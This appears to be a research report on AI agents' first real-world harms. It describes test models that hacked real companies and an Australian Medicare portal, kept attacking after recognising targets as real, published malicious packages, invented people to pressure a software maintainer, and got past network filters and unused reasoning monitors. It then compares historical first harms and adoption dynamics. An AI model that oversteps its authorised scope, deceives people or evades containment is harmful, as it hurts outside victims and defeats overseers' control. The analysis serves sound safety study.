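OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three organisations since April. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the tests, which it ran with an outside company called Irregular, were misconfigured, and the models did have internet access.

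The fictional target in one test had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. It continued after identifying the company as real. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

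Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the fictional target again shared its name with a real one, but that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents linked to Irregular's tests. Meta says its case involved neither an escape from a secure environment nor a sophisticated attack.

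Irregular told Sabin that the same security problems had led to the incidents at Google and the other developers. These incidents are therefore not independent evidence about each developer's precautions. As with the CrowdStrike outage, a fault at one supplier affected several customers at once. But the shared fault doesn't explain why some models stopped once they got online and others carried on.

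### A question about medical spending

In these tests, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all asked their agents to hack something, though the agents chose the wrong targets. But OpenAI had asked the agent that entered an Australian government system in June only to research public spending on medicine, as part of an internal test. The agent went to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent found a way in.

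Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the breach may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

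This incident did little damage, but it may be a better guide to ordinary use than the others, because any office worker could give an agent the same task. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Documents released on 23 November show that OpenAI reported the Medicare breach by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The Australian government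 plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The British runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models but doesn't develop them, had a similar problem in July, in the exercise where it gave agents internet access and switched off some filters. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

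Those percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and files it had left behind. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant.

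Some of AISI's agents, like many of OpenAI's, faced a task that seemed to have no permitted solution. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions misled them into thinking so. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs had what they needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond it. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

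AISI disclosed all this on 4 August. A second testing organisation reported further cases the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Why testers are permissive deployers

AI developers are often very permissive deployers when they run tests, because they leave out safeguards that customers get. After the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, which were missing from its tests, could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym.

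If the difference were exactly 100 times and 1% of all runs of a hacking task lacked these safeguards, those runs would cause about half of the break-ins. This is a rough illustration, since OpenAI measured its own models on one exercise and most customers never ask for anything like it.

Developers also run far more tests than a small firm could. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, about one in 23,500. At that rate, a startup running ten such tests a day would wait more than six years, on average, for its first break-in. The true rate is uncertain because the review missed a batch of runs that included the fourth incident.

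Testers have little experience with the models they test. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was internal, and two of the four models in Anthropic's incidents were an early version and a research model. Like Rogers's innovators, testers can't wait for others to try a model first and learn from their experience, but they can reduce the danger with better containment.

Adoption surveys would not have helped anyone foresee these incidents. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each answered McKinsey's survey, they would have been four of its 1,719 respondents. All four could truthfully have said that they were scaling agents, but so could many careful firms. Looking at startups and hobbyists wouldn't have helped either. Many of them are permissive, but the organisations responsible for these incidents are a much smaller group, and a regulator could name most of them.

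### Were these just containment errors?

These incidents can also be interpreted more reassuringly. In several, somebody simply left an internet connection open, and Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The developers later searched their records, informed the organisations affected and tightened their procedures, and OpenAI also paused some of its training. These developers had the staff and records to learn from their mistakes, which many startups lack.

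Some evidence also suggests that such behaviour is rare in other settings. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious as the four. Anthropic ran the search itself and used Claude to review the transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so an independent check would be valuable. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents.

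The developers' record of detecting problems is less reassuring.

| Incident | When it happened | When the tester knew | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | September |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google's three cases | May | By late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June | By 12 August | 24 September |
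| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| AISI's runs | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

AISI stopped its tests within an hour of noticing the problem, but OpenAI missed its best chance to prevent the intrusion into Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant that finding was, and they allowed the tests to resume. OpenAI had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have raised the alarm more than a day before the intrusion.

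Disclosure was uneven too. Google confirmed its incidents only after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to ETV Bharat, Google said it had no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended. In Australia, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if the company hadn't sent its email.

Calling these incidents containment errors also leaves out what the models did once they had internet access. In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than failures of alignment. By September, it had concluded instead that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued its attack and stopped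 only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulation of that kind of test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare breach is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion, although it involved another company's model.

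Better containment would probably have prevented most of these incidents, but agents may become harder to contain. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers warn security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's agents had already got past barriers the company had tested.

### What might be happening elsewhere

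AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. That is somewhat reassuring, but such behaviour would also be harder to find there. Developers keep detailed records of their agents' tests and can search millions of them for signs of a break-in, which a hobbyist or a startup is unlikely to do. The victims may not notice either. When Anthropic first contacted the organisations that its models had broken into, neither of the two it reached had detected the intrusion, so the break-ins might never have been discovered if a hobbyist's agent had been responsible.

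Customers of the leading developers normally can't switch off the safeguards, so they can't reproduce the conditions of these tests. That limits what we can learn from the tests about most firms' agents today. The tests are more relevant to people who run open-weight models, because they can remove a model's safeguards themselves and connect it to the internet. The best open-weight models are only months behind those of the leading developers.

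## Who caused the first serious harms of earlier technologies?

Reckless individuals caused the first serious harms of some earlier technologies, and ordinary users caused those of others. Examples could easily be picked to favour either group, so we apply one rule to all seven cases below. For each technology, we take the first harm that changed rules or institutions and ask whether the people who caused it were outliers or mainstream users. An outlier is someone who used the technology very differently from most users at the time. Early adoption alone doesn't make someone an outlier, just as an early adopter of agents isn't necessarily a permissive one.

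Seven cases can illustrate how first harms come about, but they can't show how often outliers cause them. They may also overrepresent lone culprits, because all seven are famous and a lone culprit helps to make a case famous.

### Four cases that point to outliers

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems. The internet was then mainly a research network, with over 60,000 computers and perhaps half a million users, according to a 1989 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

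Morris wanted to demonstrate that security was poor, and he meant the worm to spread without disrupting anyone's work. The Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), explains what went wrong. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that programmers would block it by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer, so copies accumulated and machines around the country slowed down or crashed. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but it had clogged the network and the message arrived too late.

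News reports said that the worm infected about 6,000 computers. GAO traces that number to an estimate that 10% of MIT's machines were infected, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total at 1,000 to 3,000 and the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The bottom of that range looks too low, since two government laboratories alone estimated their losses at $172,500. The worm destroyed no files, and most sites removed it within two days. Even so, the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) that month, with five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, to coordinate the response to future emergencies.

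One student alone determined when the harm happened, but the worm spread as far as it did because of other people's ordinary habits. About three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of the Unix operating system, and many sites were lax about passwords. In an earlier study, researchers had guessed up to 30% of passwords by trying the account name and a couple of variations.

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, also exploited poor passwords. It was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Mirai tried to log in to cameras, routers and video recorders with username and password combinations from a list of 62. Antonakakis, April and colleagues found in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) that it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

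Mirai's three creators were 20 and 21 years old when they pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the Justice Department. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that two of them had founded a company specialising in protecting customers from attacks like Mirai's. One creator posted the code on a criminal forum in the autumn of 2016, and other people soon built their own versions.

Some of those people caused the harm Mirai is best known for. On 21 October 2016, they attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix unreachable or unreliable for several hours. The Justice Department's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* concerns a member of the group who was a juvenile at the time. The group had been trying to take Sony's PlayStation Network offline, and Sony estimated that it lost about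 $2.7 million in net revenue. Antonakakis and colleagues had already inferred from the pattern of attacks that the disruption to Dyn's other customers was probably incidental.

The UK government's 2021 factsheet *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Bill* cites Mirai in its case for banning default passwords. Mirai mainly stopped people from reaching certain websites, so the factsheet overstates the damage when it says the attack left much of the US East Coast without internet. Parliament passed the bill in December 2022, and in 2024 the UK became the first country to ban guessable default passwords on internet-connected devices, according to The Record.

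The criminals behind Mirai were outliers, but the careless people whose devices they used were typical. Millions of households had bought connected devices, and the UK government says that consumers overwhelmingly assume these devices are secure. Fewer than 20% do anything to check or improve their security. A few manufacturers had made poor security normal by shipping devices with default passwords, so a household didn't have to be unusually careless for criminals to use its camera in the attack.

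Careless enthusiasts did play the main part in the failure of The DAO in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund run by a program instead of managers. It was built on Ethereum, a network whose programs can hold and pay out its own currency, ether. Ethereum was less than a year old, and few established companies used it for anything important. Thousands of people put in ether worth about $150 million, roughly a seventh of all existing ether, although nobody had run such a program with so much money at stake.

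When investors withdrew money, the fund's program paid them before it reduced their balance. An attacker could therefore write a program that received a payment and immediately requested another, which the fund would pay because the balance hadn't changed. On 17 June, someone used this method to take about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. Five days earlier, a founder of the company behind the code had assured investors that this kind of bug put none of their money at risk.

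The fund's rules stopped the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers wrote a change to the network that reversed the theft. Most users adopted it in July, but a minority refused on principle and kept the original version running as a separate currency. A year later, the US Securities and Exchange Commission used the case of The DAO to establish that sales of such tokens could fall under securities law.

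He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, broke a norm that almost everyone else in his field followed. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Thousands of laboratories used the same editing tool, CRISPR, and some had tried it on embryos, but scientists broadly agreed that it was far too early to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

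The scale of the harm is hard to state, because He Jiankui exposed three children to an unknown risk but nobody has publicly attributed an illness to the gene edits. It is clearer why an outlier was responsible. Careful scientists were not attempting such pregnancies at all, so their hazard rate was zero, and the first harm would have to come from someone who ignored the norm.

### Three cases that point to the mainstream

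The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC in 1952. By early 1954, de Havilland had built only about 20 of the original version. In January 1954, one of BOAC's Comets broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet flights, and engineers made changes to deal with every cause they could think of. Two weeks after flights resumed, a Comet on a South African Airways flight broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

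Britain then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness. Investigators put a whole aircraft in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate repeated flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because each flight had slightly enlarged cracks in the metal. De Havilland had tested for this problem, and its test section had survived 18,000 pressure cycles. But the company had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure to check its strength, which happened to make the metal more resistant to cracking. The test was therefore misleading, although nobody had tried to cut corners. The inquiry changed how manufacturers and regulators test aircraft for metal fatigue.

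Comet crashes had already killed dozens of people in 1953, but the new tests were a response to the 1954 losses. The airlines involved were early users of jets, but they were established companies flying an approved design. A more careful airline would have suffered the same accident if it had flown the aircraft as often.

Hospitals that used the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, were in a similar position. Its manufacturer had installed only 11 of the machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave massive overdoses to at least six patients, at least three of whom died as a result.

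One fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, appeared only when the operator typed quickly. At a cancer centre in Texas, an experienced operator selected the wrong kind of beam and corrected the entry within a few seconds, while the machine was still setting up. The software missed the correction, and the machine fired a beam far stronger than was safe. A beginner who typed slowly would probably never have triggered the fault. An earlier model had physical locks that prevented such overdoses, but the manufacturer had removed them and relied on software instead. Hospitals couldn't inspect the software, and the manufacturer at first told them that an overdose was impossible. The accidents led American regulators to pay much closer attention to software in medical devices.

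The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and companies eventually sold it in more than 40 countries, often to pregnant women with morning sickness. By the time doctors linked it to severe birth defects and Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, it had injured more than 10,000 children, many of whom died in infancy. In 1962, the US Congress tightened the rules on drug testing and required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Britain set up a committee to review the safety of drugs in 1963.

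Most people who took thalidomide noticed nothing wrong, because it damages an embryo only if the mother takes it during a few weeks of early pregnancy. The doctors and patients were ordinary, but the manufacturer is harder to defend, since it had tested the drug poorly and was slow to act on reports of nerve damage in adults. Far fewer children were injured in the United States, where the official reviewing the drug had refused to approve it without better evidence.

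### Does the pattern hold?

Outliers seem to cause the first serious harms when a technology is cheap, easy to copy and able to reach strangers. Mainstream users seem to cause them when a defect shows only after heavy use, or when access controls keep most outliers away. The seven cases fit this description only roughly.

| Case | Cheap to copy or repeat? | Could it harm strangers? | Did the defect need heavy or widespread use to show? | Who came first? |
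|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes | Yes | No | Outlier |
| Mirai | Yes | Yes | No | Outliers |
| The DAO | Yes | Mostly its own investors | No | Outliers |
| He Jiankui | Moderately, for a laboratory | No, the children of volunteers | Unknown | Outlier |
| Comet | No | Mostly its own passengers | Yes | Mainstream |
| Therac-25 | No | No, patients | Yes | Mainstream |
| Thalidomide | Yes, as a pill | No, patients and their children | Yes | Mainstream |

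Reaching strangers doesn't separate the groups well, since only the worm and Mirai clearly did so. The DAO suggests a related condition, that strangers can reach the technology. Anyone could send instructions to the fund's program, so the flaw was dangerous as soon as somebody noticed it. Low cost doesn't separate the groups well either, because thalidomide was cheap. A hidden defect separates them best, but it's easier to recognise one in hindsight, and seven hand-picked cases are a weak test of any explanation.

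The answers also depend on how broadly we define each technology. If we ask about cryptocurrency instead of programs on Ethereum, an earlier case is Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange. It collapsed in 2014 after losing hundreds of thousands of bitcoins, and Japan then began to regulate exchanges. Mt. Gox had poor controls, but typical bitcoin users had trusted it. If we ask about altering human genes instead of editing embryos, an earlier case is Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer who died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Regulators had approved the trial, and they tightened oversight afterwards.

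A broader definition can also shift a case toward permissive deployers. If the technology is modern medicines in general, thalidomide was not the first serious harm. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial medicine without checking whether the solvent was poisonous. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and Congress responded by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The manufacturer meant no harm, but it comes closer to a permissive deployer than anyone in the original seven cases except the people behind The DAO. With these definitions, the answer changes or becomes debatable in three of the seven cases.

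Speed of discovery also affects which harm seems to come first. Users reported the Morris worm within hours because their computers stopped working. Thalidomide took four years to withdraw. The first child it is known to have injured was born in December 1956, before the drug went on sale, to the family of a Grünenthal employee who had received samples. Counting harms only once institutions react will therefore tend to put conspicuous harms first and may date hidden ones years too late.

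### Which conditions do agents meet?

AI agents meet most of the conditions under which outliers cause the first serious harms. A founder can start using an agent in an afternoon, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. Agents can affect strangers, as the agent MJ Rathbun did when it attacked a volunteer's reputation, and they receive content from strangers through email and websites. A hobbyist also needs no equivalent of an aircraft certificate to run one.

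But thousands of careful organisations are also adopting a few commercial models, and a defect in one of those models could be as hard to find as a crack in a Comet. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake in one task in a million, and no firm's settings help because nobody knows what to look for. If 990 careful firms each give it 1,000 tasks a month and ten permissive deployers each give it 10,000, it performs 1.09 million tasks a month. The first disaster should come within about a month, with a 91% chance of happening at a careful firm. As in the CrowdStrike outage, following good practice would not protect the customer.

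Differences in care matter only if care prevents the mistake or limits the loss. Backups would help with a deleted database even if nobody understood why the agent deleted it, but not if the agent had been giving slightly wrong advice about thousands of patients' medicines and each answer looked reasonable. The first case of that kind of harm would probably come from a hospital with an approved product, and it might go unnoticed for a long time.

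A developer can also change which group has the first accident by controlling access. If only approved hospitals and banks can use a model, the first accident with it will almost certainly be at a hospital or a bank. It might come later than with unrestricted access, but an approved user would discover the defect. Self-driving cars are a mixed case, because companies needed permission to test them but did so on roads that other people were using.

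These precedents suggest that outliers are likely to be the first to cause harms that are visible and depend heavily on a deployer's settings, such as break-ins, deleted data and unwanted messages. Subtle errors that only statistics can reveal are more likely to appear first among typical firms, once enough of them use the same model for the same work. Slow adoption delays these errors because a rare defect has fewer chances to appear.

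### Most of the outliers acted deliberately

Most of the outliers in these cases meant to do something they knew others would object to, which seriously weakens the comparison with careless deployers. The people who attacked Dyn wanted to take services offline, and the thief who drained The DAO wanted the money. He Jiankui didn't want to injure anyone, but he knowingly did what his colleagues had agreed not to do.

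Morris is a closer match. He released the worm on purpose, but it caused damage because he misjudged how often it would copy itself. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the law at the time required prosecutors to prove only that he intended to enter the computers without permission, not that he intended the damage. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. A founder whose agent breaks into someone else's system may have intended neither the entry nor the damage.

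Among the seven cases, the investors in The DAO come closest to being careless outliers, because they meant no harm and trusted new software with too much money. But they lost money only because a thief exploited their carelessness. The original cases therefore include no careless outlier who caused the first serious harm without someone's deliberate wrongdoing. The poisonous medicine of 1937 is an example, so such people exist, but one case found by changing the definitions is weak support for expecting them to come first.

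Agents might weaken the link between harm and intent. Morris had to search for security holes himself and then decide to exploit them. OpenAI's agents found their own way into Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to attack it. If agents can both work out how to break in and decide to do it, a careless person could cause the kind of harm that used to require intent. Deployers who mean no harm greatly outnumber criminals, so even a small chance of this per deployer could matter more than the history of earlier technologies suggests.

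## Do incidents among early users make other firms more careful?

A firm that isn't sure whether agents are safe can wait and see what happens to the firms that try them first. If many firms do this, slow average adoption is partly a reaction to actual or expected accidents at other firms, and is weak evidence of how far off serious accidents are.

### Waiting for somebody else's bad news

*Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) models this decision. A new product is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Adopting a good product is worth 1 to a consumer, and adopting a bad one is worth −1. From time to time, each consumer gets a chance to adopt the product irreversibly or wait. If the product is bad, an adopter may suffer a public "breakdown", such as a serious complication after a new kind of surgery. A single breakdown proves that the product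 is bad, so nobody adopts it afterwards. Without a breakdown, everyone gradually becomes more confident that the product is good.

Suppose consumers are 75% sure that the product is good and discount future benefits at 10% a year. The expected value of adopting now is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so they lose about 0.05 for each year they wait. But waiting gives them a chance to avoid a bad product. If a bad product would break down at a rate of 0.2 a year, that chance is worth 25% × 0.2 = 0.05 a year, so adopting and waiting are equally good for them.

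The rate of breakdowns rises with the number of people who adopt. If everyone adopted at once, news would come so quickly that each person would rather wait for it, but if nobody adopted, there would be no news to wait for. So some consumers adopt while others free ride on the adopters' experience.

As consumers grow more confident, they lose more by waiting. At 90% confidence they lose 0.08 a year, and they are willing to wait only if a bad product would have breakdowns at a rate of 0.8 a year. For breakdowns to be that frequent, adoption must be four times as fast as before. Adoption in the model therefore follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly and then accelerating, even though all the consumers are identical.

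Frick and Ishii find that once some consumers are free riding, making it easier to learn from others slows adoption and leaves consumers no better off. More of them wait, so there is less experience to learn from. As partial support, they cite research in Mozambique, which found that farmers who knew many adopters of a new crop could be less likely to adopt it themselves at first.

They also consider adding one impatient consumer, who adopts at the first opportunity while the others hesitate. This consumer resembles an eager early user of agents, and is worse off when learning gets easier, because the others hold back and so provide less information.

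The model fits agents only partly. A firm can stop using an agent, although it can't always undo what the agent did. It can also adopt agents with tighter controls, an option the model leaves out. If a startup has an accident, a bank can reasonably blame the startup's set-up rather than agents in general. Real firms should therefore react less to bad news than the model's consumers do.

So far, bad news has not visibly slowed the adoption of AI in general. From late July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face, to early October, the Census Bureau's figure for American businesses using AI rose about twice as fast as it had on average over the previous eight months. But the survey counts any use of AI, so some firms may have held back on agents while still counting as AI users.

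### What happened after Tempe

Self-driving cars have a longer record of accidents and reactions. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its self-driving system was active and a human operator was behind the wheel, according to the federal investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* says the investigators found that the operator had been visually distracted throughout the trip. The investigators also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its operators. ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the car's factory-installed emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was running.

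Uber had plenty of warnings before the fatal crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that its test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. Most were minor, which may have made them seem reassuring. But even if each had carried a 2% chance of killing someone, Uber would have had a 47% chance of no deaths in all 37. Arizona's officials couldn't have judged the risk themselves, because they had collected no safety information from the companies.

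*Driving across the uncanny valley* (Crooked Timber, 2020), by a writer whose optimistic forecasts about self-driving cars had failed, blames the missed deadlines mostly on a few high-profile deaths. All but one of these involved Tesla's Autopilot, a system that assists a human driver. Technical difficulties surely contributed too. Still, self-driving cars were scarce in 2020 partly because serious harm had already occurred, so an observer would have been wrong to take their scarcity as evidence that such harm was far off.

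The Tempe crash didn't prevent another crisis. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit the pedestrian, then dragged them 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits. KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco* reports that regulators cited safety and Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the collision. Cruise replied that it had shared its video promptly, but it stopped its driverless taxis across the United States (*Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*).

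The accident also threatened Cruise's competitors, which shows that bad news from a careless firm can hold back a careful one. On the day of the suspension, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) repeated the city's call for the state to reverse the "unlimited expansion" of autonomous vehicles in general.

### Did the market reward safety?

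In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan use these companies to argue that the market disciplines careless firms. Waymo expanded cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive and was about to close, while Uber had been forced to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was also aggressive, but they thought it was too early to say how that would affect the company. They conclude that market success was "strongly correlated with safety" and that the relationship was causal.

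Waymo's progress since then supports them. By March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*, 2026). By September it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In California it reported 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, the lowest rate in seven quarters of comparable data (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). That count includes any contact, however minor.

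Waymo has had failures too. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a recall after Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. It also describes how officials in Austin reported more incidents after an earlier software update. In 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months. Its ridership in California dipped that summer, and Hubbard thinks the pause may be the reason, so Waymo may have lost some business by being cautious.

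Tesla is harder to fit into the argument. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) reports nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles in Austin between July and November 2025, or 18 per million miles, even though each car had a safety monitor. This rate is three times Waymo's later rate in California, but the places, dates and reporting rules differ. Tesla also had details of its crashes redacted until 2026, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

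Tesla still launched the Cybercab, a fully autonomous taxi, in September 2026. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) counts eight crashes in the taxi's first two months. They were less serious than they sound. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says the four in driverless service happened at about 8 kilometres an hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened during tests with a driver.

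So the most cautious company leads and two of the other three have left the market, but Tesla has expanded. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from that of other advantages, such as a wealthy parent company. Customers also can't easily compare the companies' safety, because Waymo was the only one publishing detailed enough data, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that even the comparison with human drivers was unsettled.

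Kapoor and Narayanan say that regulation played a "small but helpful" role. Its role seems larger in Cruise's case, because the California DMV suspended the company's permits. The department can do this immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). A startup doesn't need a permit to run an agent, so regulators can't stop it in the same way.

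They give social media as a counterexample, because companies neglected safety and regulators were slow to act. They attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace harm to a product. A deleted database can be traced to an agent about as easily as a crash can be traced to a car. When an agent gives slightly wrong advice to thousands of people, the harm is harder to trace, as it is with social media, and the deployer may never face a comparable reaction.

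### Who changed after the agent accidents

Some suppliers of agent tools and infrastructure reacted quickly. Railway introduced its 48-hour delay on deletions within days of the PocketOS accident, and confirmed in its list of product changes that the accident had prompted the delay. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and planned to make it clearer how much access each token gives.

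That change protects all of Railway's customers, including those who never heard of PocketOS. Prisma, which makes database software, took a similar step in July 2026. Its new version has no command for resetting a database, because agents kept wiping live ones (Madden 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). This protects only customers who install the new version. Replit responded similarly to Jason Lemkin's accident by promising a planning mode.

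Changes by individual customers vary much more. *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread started by sungkhum on Railway's forum, shows two reactions to the PocketOS accident. One customer had added an extra form of backup. A commenter wrote that people should be fine as long as they didn't keep a powerful key "in a random file like this guy did". The founder of PocketOS hadn't known how powerful his key was, so other customers could make the same mistake while believing they had learned from his.

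A company that bans the personal agent OpenClaw also protects mainly itself, and employees may get around the ban.

The AI developers made bigger changes after the incidents in their own tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August 2026. It had also paused some other training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

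OpenAI's new precautions soon proved insufficient. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then announced a broader pause on training, evaluation and other work involving tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

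If a developer shelves a model, neither careful nor careless customers can get it. But its competitors don't have to stop, and customers can keep using the models they already have.

### Why the lesson often doesn't stick

News of these incidents did reach ordinary firms. By late August, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) was using them to advise businesses on limiting agents' autonomy, containing failures and recovering from mistakes. A firm can put that advice in a policy without changing what its agents can do.

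TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* covers a survey of large organisations by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Some organisations gave their agents broad standing permissions and rarely or never reviewed them. Only 32% of all those surveyed could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Christopher Steffen, who works at the firm, said that most organisations had policies but did not fully enforce them. A single survey can't show whether enforcement has improved since the accidents.

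Current models often repeated the reported mistakes when Wang and colleagues recreated the original conditions, so a firm that hasn't changed its set-up can't rely on a newer model to avoid them.

Near misses can even make firms less careful. After catching an agent's mistake in time, one security team may conclude that it was lucky and remove some of the agent's permissions, while another may decide that its safeguards worked and give the agent more to do. Either conclusion is reasonable after one near miss, but the second is more convenient because it lets the firm use the agent more.

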